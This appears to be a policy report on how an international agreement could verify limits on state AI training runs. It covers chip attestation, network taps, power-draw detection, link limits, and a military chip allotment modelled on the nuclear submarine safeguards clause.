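The bill and the software both serve American export controls. The bill covers chips in foreign countries, and the software helps owners prove their chips' locations to American auditors. China would learn nothing from either about a secret data center in Utah. An agreement between the United States and China would need the same checks on chips in the United States, with results that Chinese officials could read.

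### Networks with no outside connection

A server on the internet can't time a reply from a classified network like the one Venado runs on, because that network isn't connected to the internet. Attestation services often need an internet connection too. One Intel service, for example, forwards evidence from Nvidia chips to Nvidia's online verifier. If the verifier is unavailable, Intel's service issues no result, and after a long delay the challenge may expire.

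The signatures work without the internet. An inspector could carry a challenge into the building, have the host enter it, and check the signed reply later against a stored copy of the manufacturer's certificates. The reply might take hours to reach the verifier, which would make its timing useless, but an inspector who could see that the reply came from a chip in the rack wouldn't need to measure a delay.

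Shavit also accounted for isolated networks. The chip can keep its fingerprints in a small memory that only the firmware can write to, and inspectors can read them months later. The host could also remove the storage drives and send the server to a neutral site, so no inspector has to enter the building. At a military depot, the stored fingerprints would fill the gap in the random checks, because a server taken from a forbidden run would arrive with that run's fingerprints on its chips.

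### When the host owns the building

All of this relies on the chip's own defenses, and a state can keep its chips in a laboratory for as long as it likes. Shavit accepts the general view among hardware security specialists that someone with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's attestation. In October 2025, American university researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract signing keys from Intel server processors, then used the keys to forge attestations. They attacked general-purpose processors rather than AI chips, but a government laboratory would have far better equipment.

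Shavit's answer is to inspect the chips for damage. Most physical attacks leave marks that are very hard to hide, especially if the manufacturer adds packaging that shows tampering. Inspectors need to find only one altered chip. Because extracting the key from one chip lets a state impersonate only that chip, a state preparing a 90-day run of 10^27 FLOP would have to alter about 325,000 H100s without leaving a visible mark on any that inspectors might choose.

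This works poorly against attacks that leave no marks. Shavit mentions that an attacker might steal a key by observing a chip's behavior from outside. A firmware flaw or help from the manufacturer would be worse, because a state could use either to turn off the logging on every chip at once.

### Trusting the manufacturer's keys

Nvidia describes the chain of certificates for its network switches, which probably resembles the one for its AI chips. The chain starts with a root authority that the company manages, followed by an authority at headquarters and one for each factory. The factory authorities certify the individual devices. According to Nvidia, only the device has its own private key, so the company can't sign as an existing device. But whoever controls the root authority can certify a new key for a device that doesn't exist.

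A state could use fake chips to hide the removal of real ones, though it would gain nothing by inventing extra chips under an agreement that sets a maximum. It could move 50,000 chips from a declared site to a secret one and leave behind a few computers with newly certified keys to answer in their place. Every remote check would pass, and only someone who opened the racks would notice. Shavit adds that a chipmaker working with its government could build firmware with a hidden way to disable the logging.

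Thieves could also steal a manufacturer's keys. In February 2022 a group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's network and leaked certificates the company had used to sign software, and criminals soon used them to sign malware. The leak did not include chip identity keys. But under an arms agreement, the root key would be a target for every large intelligence agency.

China has already alleged that American chips contain hidden features. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' demands for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches. That November, Reuters reported that Beijing had told state-funded data centers to stop using foreign AI chips. The accusation also helped Chinese chipmakers, so it may not show what officials believed. Still,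 a mandatory tracking feature makes the accusation easier to believe. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* raises the question of whether such features would damage foreign trust in American technology.

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the US government give Nvidia a defense contract to design verification hardware and use emergency powers to make the company prioritize the work. That might be the fastest way to get the hardware built, but Chinese officials would have a strong reason to distrust hardware designed under a US defense contract.

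Moving production to a neutral country wouldn't necessarily help. For decades, governments around the world bought cipher machines from Crypto AG, a Swiss company, partly because Switzerland was neutral. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned the company, and they rigged its machines so they could read customers' messages.

American officials would not trust reports from Chinese chips either, because the chips' certificates would presumably come from Huawei or another Chinese company. From December 2027, US law will restrict federal purchases of electronics that contain chips from three Chinese manufacturers. A Chinese component in an office printer would be much easier to accept than a part, approved by Chinese engineers, that could read the memory of the NSA's AI chips.

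A digital signature can leak secrets. In 1978 American officials were considering a system that would let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The system's reports would have carried digital signatures that the United States couldn't forge. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, showed that such signatures could contain hidden data. Ten hidden bits are enough to identify one silo among 1,000, since ten bits have 1,024 possible values.

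AI chips could leak information in the same way. ECDSA, the signature method that Nvidia lists for its switches, uses a random number for each signature, and a rigged device could set that number to encode a few bits about its work. Designers could avoid this by using a method that allows only one valid signature for each message. The host would still have to worry about subtler signals, such as small variations in reply timing.

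### Limits and licenses

Chips could also enforce an agreement instead of just recording violations. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* describes programmable devices that would apply rules agreed on by several governments and block forbidden work.

One version is a license, a signed code without which the chip stops or slows down. A license might cover a fixed period or a fixed amount of calculation. It suits isolated networks because somebody can carry the code in by hand. If a secret site with 20,000 H100s received a license for 10^25 FLOP a month, about half of what the chips could do at 40% utilization, a training run of 10^27 FLOP would take more than eight years. But the license would restrict inference just as much as training, so analysts who needed more translations during a crisis would run out of computing.

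Restricting the connections between chips might be more acceptable. If a chip could exchange data quickly with only a few others, it could still run finished models but would be very inefficient at training large ones. This would suit an agency like the NSA, which runs a model that a company trained elsewhere. Shavit suggests such a restriction for exempt chips but leaves open how inspectors would confirm it was in place.

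Armed forces would object to licenses mainly because whoever issues them could shut down the chips. If the United States and China had to sign each license together, either could disable the other's military AI by refusing. Baker and colleagues advise requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. The chips would then keep working unless all the parties agreed to stop them. Generals might accept that, but the accused state could block its own punishment.

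Nvidia's experience with cryptocurrency suggests that such limits are also hard to maintain. In 2021 it began selling gaming cards designed to mine Ethereum at half speed, so that miners would leave them for gamers. Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally released a test driver that removed the limit from one model. By May 2022 a mining software company had worked out how to restore full speed. Lapsus$, the group that stole the signing certificates, had demanded that Nvidia remove the limit. A state evading an arms agreement would put far more effort into removing a limit than these attackers, who only wanted cheaper mining.

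### Hardware that both sides could inspect

One response to mutual suspicion is to publish the design of the chip's security module, the small part that stores the keys and checks the firmware. Chinese engineers can then look for backdoors themselves. Shavit points to two such designs. Google's OpenTitan project produced one, and Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD agreed to build the other, Caliptra, into their chips.

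They can't tell from the design whether the factory followed it. To check, they would have to take finished chips apart, image the circuits and compare them with the design. If 5% of the chips were rigged, imaging 59 random ones would give a 95% chance of finding at least one, and destroying 59 chips would cost very little by the standards of a data center. The imaging is the difficult part, because an H100 has 80 billion transistors, and Baker and colleagues list comparing a scanned layout with its design as an open research problem.

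A small, separate security module made with older, larger circuits would be easier to image. Both governments could help design it, each could take random samples apart, and the firmware could require both countries' signatures. But then every firmware fix on the NSA's chips would need Chinese approval. To get it, American engineers would have to show Chinese engineers the flaw while the NSA's chips were still vulnerable.

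| Proposal | Problem it addresses | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed identity and firmware | Fake chips, altered firmware | On sale, with the manufacturer as judge |
| Location by signal delay | Chips moved abroad | In early use; can't reach isolated networks |
| Published security designs | Backdoors in the design | Designs exist |
| Scanning finished chips | Changes made at the factory | Research |
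| Logging of model weights | Hidden training runs | Design on paper |
| Joint security module | Control of keys and firmware | Proposal |

Scher and Thiergart estimate that a device installed beside the chip to confirm its location would take one to two years to develop, and about another year to mass-produce and fit to existing hardware. Features inside the chip take longer to spread, because owners have to replace their current chips.

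If every new chip had the necessary features and computing capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year, those chips would provide about 62% of the world's capacity after one year and 85% after two. But the roughly 50 million H100-equivalents made before the change could still be running, enough for about 150 simultaneous 90-day runs of 10^27 FLOP. Inspectors would have to find these chips before retrofitting or retiring them, and Scher and Thiergart expect that to depend on self-reporting, intelligence and whistleblowers. A state planning a secret run would have a strong reason to keep its older chips and could hide them in a classified data center.

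## Monitoring workloads from outside the chip

Inspectors who don't trust a state's chips can measure them from outside with their own equipment. A chip has to draw power and exchange data with neighboring chips, whatever its firmware reports.

Baker and colleagues rely on such equipment for two of their six layers of verification, each of which should work even if the other five fail. One layer taps the network cables between chips. The other combines analog sensors, such as power meters, with recomputation, which means repeating part of the declared work to check the declared result. The remaining four are the chip's own security features, whistleblowers, staff interviews and espionage. The three layers that depend on people need little preparation, so governments could use them soonest. A determined state could probably get around the technical layers until researchers solve a long list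 of problems, most of which were getting little or no attention in early 2025.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What the verifier learns about the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network tap | Traffic between servers | Hashes, with times | Nothing, until it asks to check a sample |
| Recomputation | Model, inputs and recorded answers | Match or mismatch | Whether the declared model gave those answers |
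| Power sensor | Current or power, at least twice a second | An alarm or no alarm | Whether the chips seem to be training, or doing undeclared work |
| Link limit | Cables and data rates between groups of chips | The largest linked group | A ceiling on the size of any one job |

### Network taps

A network tap copies the data that passes through a cable. The working draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes how a rival could use taps without receiving any of the data:

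1. A tap on each server's network cable turns the traffic into hashes.
2. The verifier receives only the hashes. The operator keeps the traffic itself.
3. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to bring the matching traffic to a sealed room with no outside connection.
4. Computers in the room check the traffic against the hashes, test whether it fits the declared work, and release an answer in a format both sides agreed on beforehand.

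The hashes stop the operator from altering its records later, as in Shavit's scheme for logging model weights. The draft assumes that neither government will trust a chip the other made, even after inspecting it. Several simple devices from different suppliers would therefore hash the same traffic, and their results would have to match. Cameras or guards would watch the devices.

A tap between individual chips would reveal the most, but Baker and colleagues consider it very hard to install, because those links carry about a terabyte per second through proprietary hardware. Links between servers carry about a tenth as much and are easier to modify. A tap there that stored everything would still fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it would have to process the data as it passed or keep only samples. If the servers encrypt their traffic, the operator also has to bring the keys to the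 room.

Taps between servers miss traffic among the eight chips inside a single server. This hardly matters for a limit on large training runs, since eight H100s would need about 10,000 years to reach 10^27 FLOP.

### Recomputation in a room both sides trust

Inference is the easier kind of work to repeat. The verifier loads the declared model, gives it a recorded question and compares its answer with the recorded one. Models often choose their words partly at random, so the operator has to record the random numbers too. Chips also round decimal numbers, so the result can depend on the order in which they add them. Baker and colleagues suggest using whole numbers, for which the order makes no difference, and repeating each batch of questions together. The answers should then match exactly, apart from rare hardware faults.

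Training is harder to check because, as Shavit acknowledged, an operator could forge the training records. The operator might splice together pieces of different runs, and a random sample would rarely include a point where they join. It might also write code that appears to train a model but actually copies finished weights hidden in the training data. A verifier could make such forgeries harder by requiring random starting weights and a random data order, though researchers have tested these defenses only a little.

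The room has to satisfy both sides. In one arrangement that Baker and colleagues describe, the verifier supplies and operates the computers in an inner room, while the host controls an outer room. The host blocks radio signals and checks that no one leaves with a storage device. The verifier can trust the result because the computers are its own, and the host can limit how much information gets out.

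Harack and colleagues propose a similar pairing, with simple verification hardware in every data center and one mutually verified data center to run the confidential checks. They deliberately assumed difficult conditions, in which training works almost as well when a state spreads it over many sites, algorithms improve quickly, and a treaty covers secret military uses. Under those conditions, they judge that nobody could verify rules on data center computing today, but that governments could after five years of serious effort. For AI in weapons, they expect only limited verification after the same effort.

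The working draft sets a more ambitious timeline. Its target is a system that operators can add to existing chips within weeks or months, for less than 10% of the cost of the hardware and ideally less than 1%. For a site with 20,000 H100s, worth about $900 million at the Omaha price, that means less than $90 million and ideally less than $9 million. Nobody has built the system. Baker and colleagues warn that precise monitoring might take one device per chip, or millions worldwide. Using one per rack would cut the number at this site from 20,000 to 625, but with larger errors.

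### Checking a site that declares only inference

Suppose the site's operator says that its 20,000 chips only answer questions, using a model that fits in one eight-chip server. A tap on each of the 2,500 servers produces one hash a minute, for a total of 3.6 million a day. The verifier picks 300 of these hashes and repeats the minute of work behind each one. This would take a similar server five hours and cost about $80 at $2 per chip-hour.

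If all 300 match, the verifier can be 95% confident that undeclared traffic filled less than 1% of the server-minutes. One percent of the site is 200 chips, which would need 400 years to reach 10^27 FLOP.

A mismatch is harder to interpret. If the traffic doesn't fit its hash, the operator has changed or lost the record. If it fits but the model gives a different answer, the site may have run something else, or a chip may have made an error. According to the working draft, an agreement would collapse if the verifier treated every fault as cheating, and would deter nobody if operators could explain away every anomaly as a fault. The two sides would have to agree in advance how to follow up a mismatch, for example by taking a larger sample from the same servers. If 2,000 of the chips were secretly training a model, about 30 of the 300 samples would fail, which would be very hard to attribute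 to chance.

Matching answers don't prove that the chips did nothing else in the same minute. Baker and colleagues would check for this by comparing the time the chips were active with the time the declared work should have taken:

$$\text{chip-hours explained} = \frac{\text{declared FLOP}}{\text{peak FLOP per hour} \times \text{utilization}}$$

The site has 480,000 chip-hours a day. Suppose the declared work would fill all of them at 40% utilization. If the operator's engineers have secretly reached 50%, the work takes only 384,000 chip-hours, which leaves the equivalent of 4,000 chips free. Those chips could perform 10^26 FLOP in about two years, but to train one model together they would have to exchange data through the taps.

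### The pulse of a training run

A power meter works without access to the operator's data. It could detect the pulse that Parshall looked for on the grid, which arises during training because chips draw less power while exchanging results than while calculating. Scher and Thiergart cite Meta's training of Llama 3.1, during which the data center's power use jumped by tens of megawatts. Power use during inference is much less regular because users' requests start and finish at different times.

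Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, test whether a meter on a building's main supply could pick out this pulse. The pulse drifts as chips overheat or slow down, so a search for one fixed frequency loses it. Their detector splits five minutes of readings into 16-second frames that overlap, measures the strength of each frequency in each frame, and looks for a strong line that moves only gradually. Its score is

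$$V = \frac{1}{J}\max_{f_1,\dots,f_J}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{J} L_j(f_j) - \sum_{j=2}^{J}\left|f_j-f_{j-1}\right|\right]$$

Here *J* is the number of frames, and *L* measures how far a frequency stands out from the typical level in its frame. The second sum penalizes jumps in frequency between frames, measured in steps of 1/16 of a cycle per second.

The detector caught at least 96% of the training runs, with false alarms in 1% of the five-minute windows, provided the meter took two readings a second and averaged each over no more than half a second. The fixed-frequency search caught 98% when the pulse was steady, but only 23% when it drifted moderately.

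Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways of hiding the pulse. Varying the amount of work in each training step was the most effective and hid up to 73% of the five-minute windows, but the detector still caught 87% of such runs over a full day. In a trial with a small language model, this method also nearly doubled the computing needed to reach the same quality, though the increase could be quite different for a frontier model.

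All the power readings came from a simulation, and Kimpson and colleagues haven't compared its inference half with real measurements. They searched for cycles of about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, much shorter than the steps in the training jobs that Parshall recorded. The detector might miss those jobs unless the verifier also searched for longer cycles. A state could also use batteries to smooth out the pulse, and the verifier would then need a meter between the batteries and the chips. Some innocent work, such as processing a large batch of documents, may also produce a pulse.

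Measurements on real hardware exist for single chips. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 and recorded the current as the chip ran 17 language models and 25 other jobs. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. It performed worst when the operator trained only a small add-on to a model and mixed the updates with ordinary inference. In that case it detected between 48% and 88% of the training, depending on the model, or at least 98% once it also checked for the brief dip in power that occurs when the weights change. Disguising the training slowed it by 28% to 69%.

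*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) makes the same distinction using the chip's own sensors. This method needs no new equipment, but the operator could falsify the readings, as with Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence.

A verifier could instead record the permitted work and treat anything different as suspicious. Kimpson (2026) tested this in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, with 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200 and a very small model. The monitor caught all 188 bursts of training hidden in declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, separate monitors on 20,000 chips would raise more than 2,000 false alarms an hour, so the verifier would have to look for alarms on many chips at once.

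This method depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson mixed 18 five-second stretches of training into the 340 that set the alarm threshold, the monitor completely missed the best-hidden training, with no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would therefore have to witness the recording and make sure the operator wasn't training anything at the time. An alarm also shows only that the chip did something undeclared, which could be a weather forecast rather than training.

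### How much work a power meter can miss

Power is a poor guide to the amount of calculation. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured what each operation costs on Nvidia's A100, the generation before the H100. A 16-bit operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), mostly depending on the numbers involved. An operator could claim to be processing expensive numbers, process cheap ones, and spend the energy it saved on hidden work:

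$$\text{hidden operations} \le \frac{(r_{\max}-r_{\min})\times\text{declared operations} + \Delta E}{r_{\text{hidden}}}$$

Each *r* is the energy per operation, and Δ*E* is the uncertainty about the energy the chip uses for everything else. The least energy a hidden operation used was 0.51 picojoules, so the energy saved on one declared operation would supply about two hidden ones. But that figure is for multiplying zeros, which is useless. In part of a real language model, an operation used at least 2.53 picojoules, so the same saving would supply less than half of one.

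In the worst case, the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work might use a faster number format. In a test, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41% of capacity without using more energy than an honest run. If the same share could be hidden at the 20,000-chip site, it would equal the capacity of 8,200 chips, enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in about a year.

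Recomputing the declared work lowers the worst case to 34%, and stricter assumptions about the hidden work and the chip's idle power lower it to 5.9%. But both figures depend on the verifier knowing the chip's clock speed, which nobody has a practical way to measure from outside. Kimpson and colleagues also measured chips one at a time, so the uncertainty for a whole building could differ.

### Limits on links between chips

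Shavit suggested restricting the connections of exempt chips. The same restriction could also apply to the cables between groups of chips, where inspectors can check it. Scher and Thiergart explain that this affects training more than inference, because copies of a model that train together have to share the adjustments each one calculates, while copies that answer different questions don't need to communicate.

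Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and a full set of adjustments to them takes up 2 terabytes. If each group of chips has an outside connection of one gigabit per second, sending one set takes 4.4 hours, and normal training sends one at every step. A group generating text at 10,000 words a second needs only about half a megabit per second, so the same connection has 2,000 times the capacity needed to send its answers.

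Inspectors would check the cables and the devices that limit the cables' speed. If no group had more than 1,024 H100s, the inspectors could state that no job linked more than that. At 40% utilization, a job of that size would take 78 years to reach 10^27 FLOP and almost eight to reach 10^26. It would reach 10^25 in nine months, so an agreement with a limit that low would require smaller groups.

Scher and Thiergart warn that advances in distributed training may defeat this method. If groups exchanged adjustments only once every 500 ten-second steps and compressed them to a quarter of their size, each exchange would take 67 of the 83 minutes available. A limit of 10 megabits per second would stretch the exchange to more than four days and still leave plenty of bandwidth for answers. Somebody could carry the adjustments between groups on a pocket-sized drive, so the inspectors would need cameras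 or sealed halls as well.

### Training that consists mostly of inference

Developers increasingly train models with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, software scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, and it can take most of the computing.

A state could exploit this by splitting the work between sites. Suppose four-fifths of a 10^27 FLOP run goes into generating attempts. A declared inference site could generate them and send the text to a secret site, which would do only the remaining 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The secret site would then need 65,000 H100s for 90 days instead of 325,000, which would make it harder to find.

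Power readings at the declared site would look like inference because the chips are doing inference. Recomputing the answers would produce a match, since the declared model wrote them. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that one defense against forged training records also fails, because nobody can shuffle the data in advance if the model produces it during training.

The best clue would be how often the inference site's model changes. The secret site has to keep sending back improved versions, or the attempts generated there soon come from an outdated model. A verifier could require the inference site to announce every model change, and check during recomputation that the weights stayed the same between announcements. A new model every few hours would be suspicious. But commercial services also update their models, and a patient state could update less often.

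In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) expects that the distinction between training and inference may become an unreliable basis for rules on AI. An agreement could count a model's attempts at answering as part of the training run, but inspectors would then have to find out what the answers were for.

### The same site with a classified model

If the 20,000 chips belong to an intelligence agency and run a secret model on intercepted phone calls, the taps can still produce hashes and the verifier can still pick 300 of them. But the check fails at the next step, when the agency has to bring the model and the intercepts into a room full of a rival's computers.

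In principle, only the agreed answer leaves the room. But 300 separate results could carry 300 bits of hidden information if the verifier had rigged its computers, so the agency would probably insist on a single result for the whole batch. It would also have to store the intercepts for as long as the verifier might ask for them. Baker and colleagues consider such storage a risk. They suggest letting people with small amounts of data simply declare that they comply, but an agency with 20,000 chips would be very unlikely to qualify.

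The agency might offer to repeat the work on its own computers and report the result, but the verifier would have to take the agency's word for it. The limits that power readings place on hidden work also depend on recomputation, since even the 116% figure assumes that somebody has confirmed that the declared work ran. Kimpson's monitor has a similar problem, because inspectors who can't look at the secret job can't be sure that the monitor's reference recording was free of training.

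The pulse detector could still work, since it requires no information about the model. The agency wouldn't want to give a rival two power readings a second, but an information barrier could calculate the detector's score and show only a green or red light. The score ignores the overall level of power. A green light would be moderately good evidence that no large, regular training run was under way, though a red light might mean only that the agency was translating a large batch of calls.

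The strongest remaining claim is that no job at the site linked more than 1,024 chips. Inspectors could check the cables and install the speed limiters while the computers were off, then seal the connections. They would learn nothing about the model or the phone calls. Under these limits, the agency would need years instead of months to reach 10^26 FLOP, even if it used 8-bit arithmetic to halve the time.

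The agency would give up little, because a trillion-parameter model fits in the memory of a few dozen H100s. But the link limit wouldn't stop the site from generating attempts for a model being trained elsewhere, since a 10-megabit connection can easily carry the text.

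## What an international agreement could verify about state training runs

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and set up a new dialogue in 2026. Nothing they have published limits training runs or lets either government check how the other uses its chips.

The new dialogue follows from President Trump's meeting with President Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* counts the planned safety discussions among that summit's most important results. When Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for incidents.

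The United States and China don't use the same name for the technology. The White House calls it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI in general. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed on that name. The Chinese text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses only "AI", as does Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). A treaty limiting "superintelligence" would have to settle whether the word covers an army's translation model or only systems far more capable than people.

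Anyone can check whether the dialogue meets, but the incident channel is harder to check because its rules are unspecified. Before the September summit, Lim and Kok described a proposal to give notice of AI incidents that threaten national security (*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026). Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would qualify. In mid-November, officials still hadn't said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

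A duty to report incidents can be verified only if outsiders can detect the incidents independently. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to announce long-range missile launches at least a day ahead, and each could check the other's compliance because it could detect launches by satellite. In 1986 Swedish instruments picked up fallout from Chernobyl before Moscow admitted the accident. If a model got out of its operators' control on a classified network, a foreign government might have nothing to detect.

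The United States and China also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* would adapt existing defense lines to incidents involving military AI. Those lines haven't always worked. In February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from the US defense secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

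### The November statement on military decisions

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterward that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent described the agreement both as covering "any military decisions" and as covering only "major" military actions. A drone that picks its own target in a skirmish might violate the first version but not the second.

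This goes further than a November 2024 agreement on AI in nuclear command and control, which Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) suggested as the basis for talks on military AI. But *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the new understanding will work. Compliance would be very difficult to check, because an officer who approves a machine's suggestions every 20 seconds is still involved in each decision, and engineers can remove the approval step with a software update. The understanding also concerns how armed forces use AI, so a state could comply fully while training a model of any size.

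BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders also agreed on "minimum guardrails" but doesn't list any. A week before the summit, Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But in September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

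### Five designs

An agreement that did cover training could treat a state's own runs in several ways.

| Design | What the state accepts | What others could verify about its secret runs |
|---|---|---|
| Policy statement | A promise about its conduct | Nothing |
| Declared chip totals | A count of all its chips, with spot checks | The most computing it could do |
| Civilian limit with a military exemption | Checks on companies only | Nothing |
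| Military allotment | A fixed number of chips whose use nobody inspects | That those chips couldn't have exceeded the limit |
| Limit with no exemption | Checks at every large site | In principle, whether any declared chips broke the limit |

A country's declared total of AI chips is of limited use for verifying its training runs. If a country declared five million H100-equivalents and inspectors confirmed the number, that would rule out almost nothing, because those chips together could finish a run of 10^27 FLOP in about six days. The total would become informative only if the country listed its military chips separately. A national total would still provide a baseline for a later treaty, and governments could start exchanging totals without agreeing on any limit.

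An agreement that exempts the armed forces is the easiest to negotiate, and such exemptions have become common in AI law. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but exempts systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI excludes national defense.

A military exemption also weakens the checks on companies. If a limit stopped an American company from training a larger model, the Pentagon could hire the company to train it on an air base, with the same engineers and the same kind of chips. Inspectors would find no violation at the company's own data centers, and other governments would have to rely entirely on the Pentagon's restraint.

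### The submarine exemption

The military exemption in nuclear safeguards has more conditions than the ones in AI law. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bans most of its members from having nuclear weapons but doesn't ban nuclear-powered submarines. When negotiators wrote the standard safeguards agreement in the early 1970s, Italy and the Netherlands wanted to keep the option of building nuclear-powered warships. Paragraph 14 of the agreement lets a state withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a military use that the treaty allows.

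The state must first tell the IAEA what it is doing and promise that the material won't go into weapons. The state and the agency then agree, as far as possible, on how long or under what circumstances inspections will be suspended. The state must keep the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the withdrawn material, and inspections resume when the material returns to peaceful use. But the agency has no right to approve the military activity or learn its classified details.

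For half a century no state used the clause. Canada might have been the first, but it canceled its plan for nuclear submarines in 1989. In 2021 the United States and Britain agreed to help Australia acquire nuclear submarines under the AUKUS pact. Brazil, which is developing its own, opened talks with the IAEA in 2022.

The reactors in American and British submarines run on weapons-grade uranium, and outside experts estimate that each holds hundreds of kilograms, enough for many bombs. China argues that the transfer to Australia violates the purpose of the treaty and that all the agency's members should decide how to handle it. Australia replies that the reactors will arrive as sealed, welded units, that it won't enrich or reprocess uranium, and that it and the agency should work out the arrangement themselves. Some Western specialists worry less about Australia than about the next state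 to use the clause. A government could withdraw uranium from inspection for a submarine it never finishes. Iran told the agency in 2018 that it planned to build naval reactors.

This precedent supports a military allotment of chips in that states agreed to declare how much material they had withdrawn while keeping its use secret. But exempt chips would be harder to monitor than exempt fuel. Uranium sealed in a submarine reactor can't be in a bomb at the same time, whereas an exempt chip can start a forbidden training run without being moved. Inspectors can also measure fuel when it comes back, but a chip returning from secret work holds no record of what it calculated unless its firmware kept a log.

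The clause also applies only to states without nuclear weapons. The treaty lets the United States and China keep theirs, and both accept IAEA inspections only at civilian facilities they have offered. An agreement covering their military data centers would therefore require more of them than nuclear safeguards ever have.

### What 20,000 uninspected chips could do

The nuclear clause sets no maximum on the material a state can withdraw. An agreement on AI could set one. Suppose each state may keep 20,000 H100s for secret work. Other governments verify the number, for instance by calling random serial numbers to a depot, and never ask what the chips do. In a year at 40% utilization, the chips could perform

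$$20{,}000 \times 9.89\times10^{14} \times 0.4 \times 3.16\times10^{7} \approx 2.5\times10^{26}\ \text{FLOP}$$

That is a quarter of a 10^27 limit and about half the largest run Epoch AI knew of in July 2026. A rival who trusted the count could rule out a forbidden run lasting up to a year on those chips without seeing any code.

However, the 40% utilization is an engineering assumption. With 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilization, the chips could do 5 × 10^26 operations in a year, and if they somehow ran at full 8-bit speed all year, they would reach 1.2 × 10^27. Scher and colleagues close part of this gap in their draft agreement by counting the higher of the 16-bit equivalent and the total number of operations. Cautious negotiators would do the same and also leave a margin.

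The table shows how large an allotment could be without making a forbidden run possible. The last column assumes that a state uses 8-bit arithmetic and is willing to wait two years.

| Limit on a training run | Largest allotment, one year at 16 bits | Largest allotment, two years at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 80,000 H100s | 20,000 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 800 | 200 |
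| 10^24 FLOP | 80 | 20 |

Even the allotment in the first row would be tight for intelligence agencies. The $9 billion that American spy agencies reportedly requested would buy at least 200,000 H100-equivalents at the prices of Google's Omaha site, enough for 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. The agencies may want those chips only to run finished models, but the calculation can't distinguish that from training. The allotment works only while a state's secret inference requires much less computing than a forbidden training run.

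### What breaks the bound

The calculation assumes that the state has only 20,000 chips for secret work and trains a model from scratch within a year using publicly known methods. A state could violate each of these assumptions.

**Undeclared chips.** To reach 10^27 FLOP in a year, the state would need 60,000 H100s beyond its allotment. Hiding them would take about six sites, each just small enough that satellites might miss it. If the state spread the training over two years, it would need only about two such sites. The allotment would also give it a legal reason to employ the engineers, buy the spare parts and guard the buildings that an illegal program needs.

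A state could make up for a limited number of chips by training for longer. At 40% utilization and 16-bit precision, 20,000 chips reach 10^27 FLOP in four years. Waiting that long makes sense mainly if the agreement has slowed everyone else down. Negotiators could shrink the allotment or require the state to periodically delete all saved models, though nobody could verify the deletion without going inside the facility.

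If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given model to a third each year, 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP will be enough next year to train a model that takes 7.5 × 10^26 today, and enough the year after to train one that takes 2.2 × 10^27 today. To hold capability constant, the military would have to give up working chips every year because of progress in published research, reducing its allotment from 20,000 chips to about 6,700 and then 2,200.

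The computing needed to train a model doesn't fall at a steady rate. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that a single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of 7.2. A laboratory that secretly discovered something similar could stay within its chip allotment, pass every chip count and train a model that outsiders thought was impossible with so few chips.

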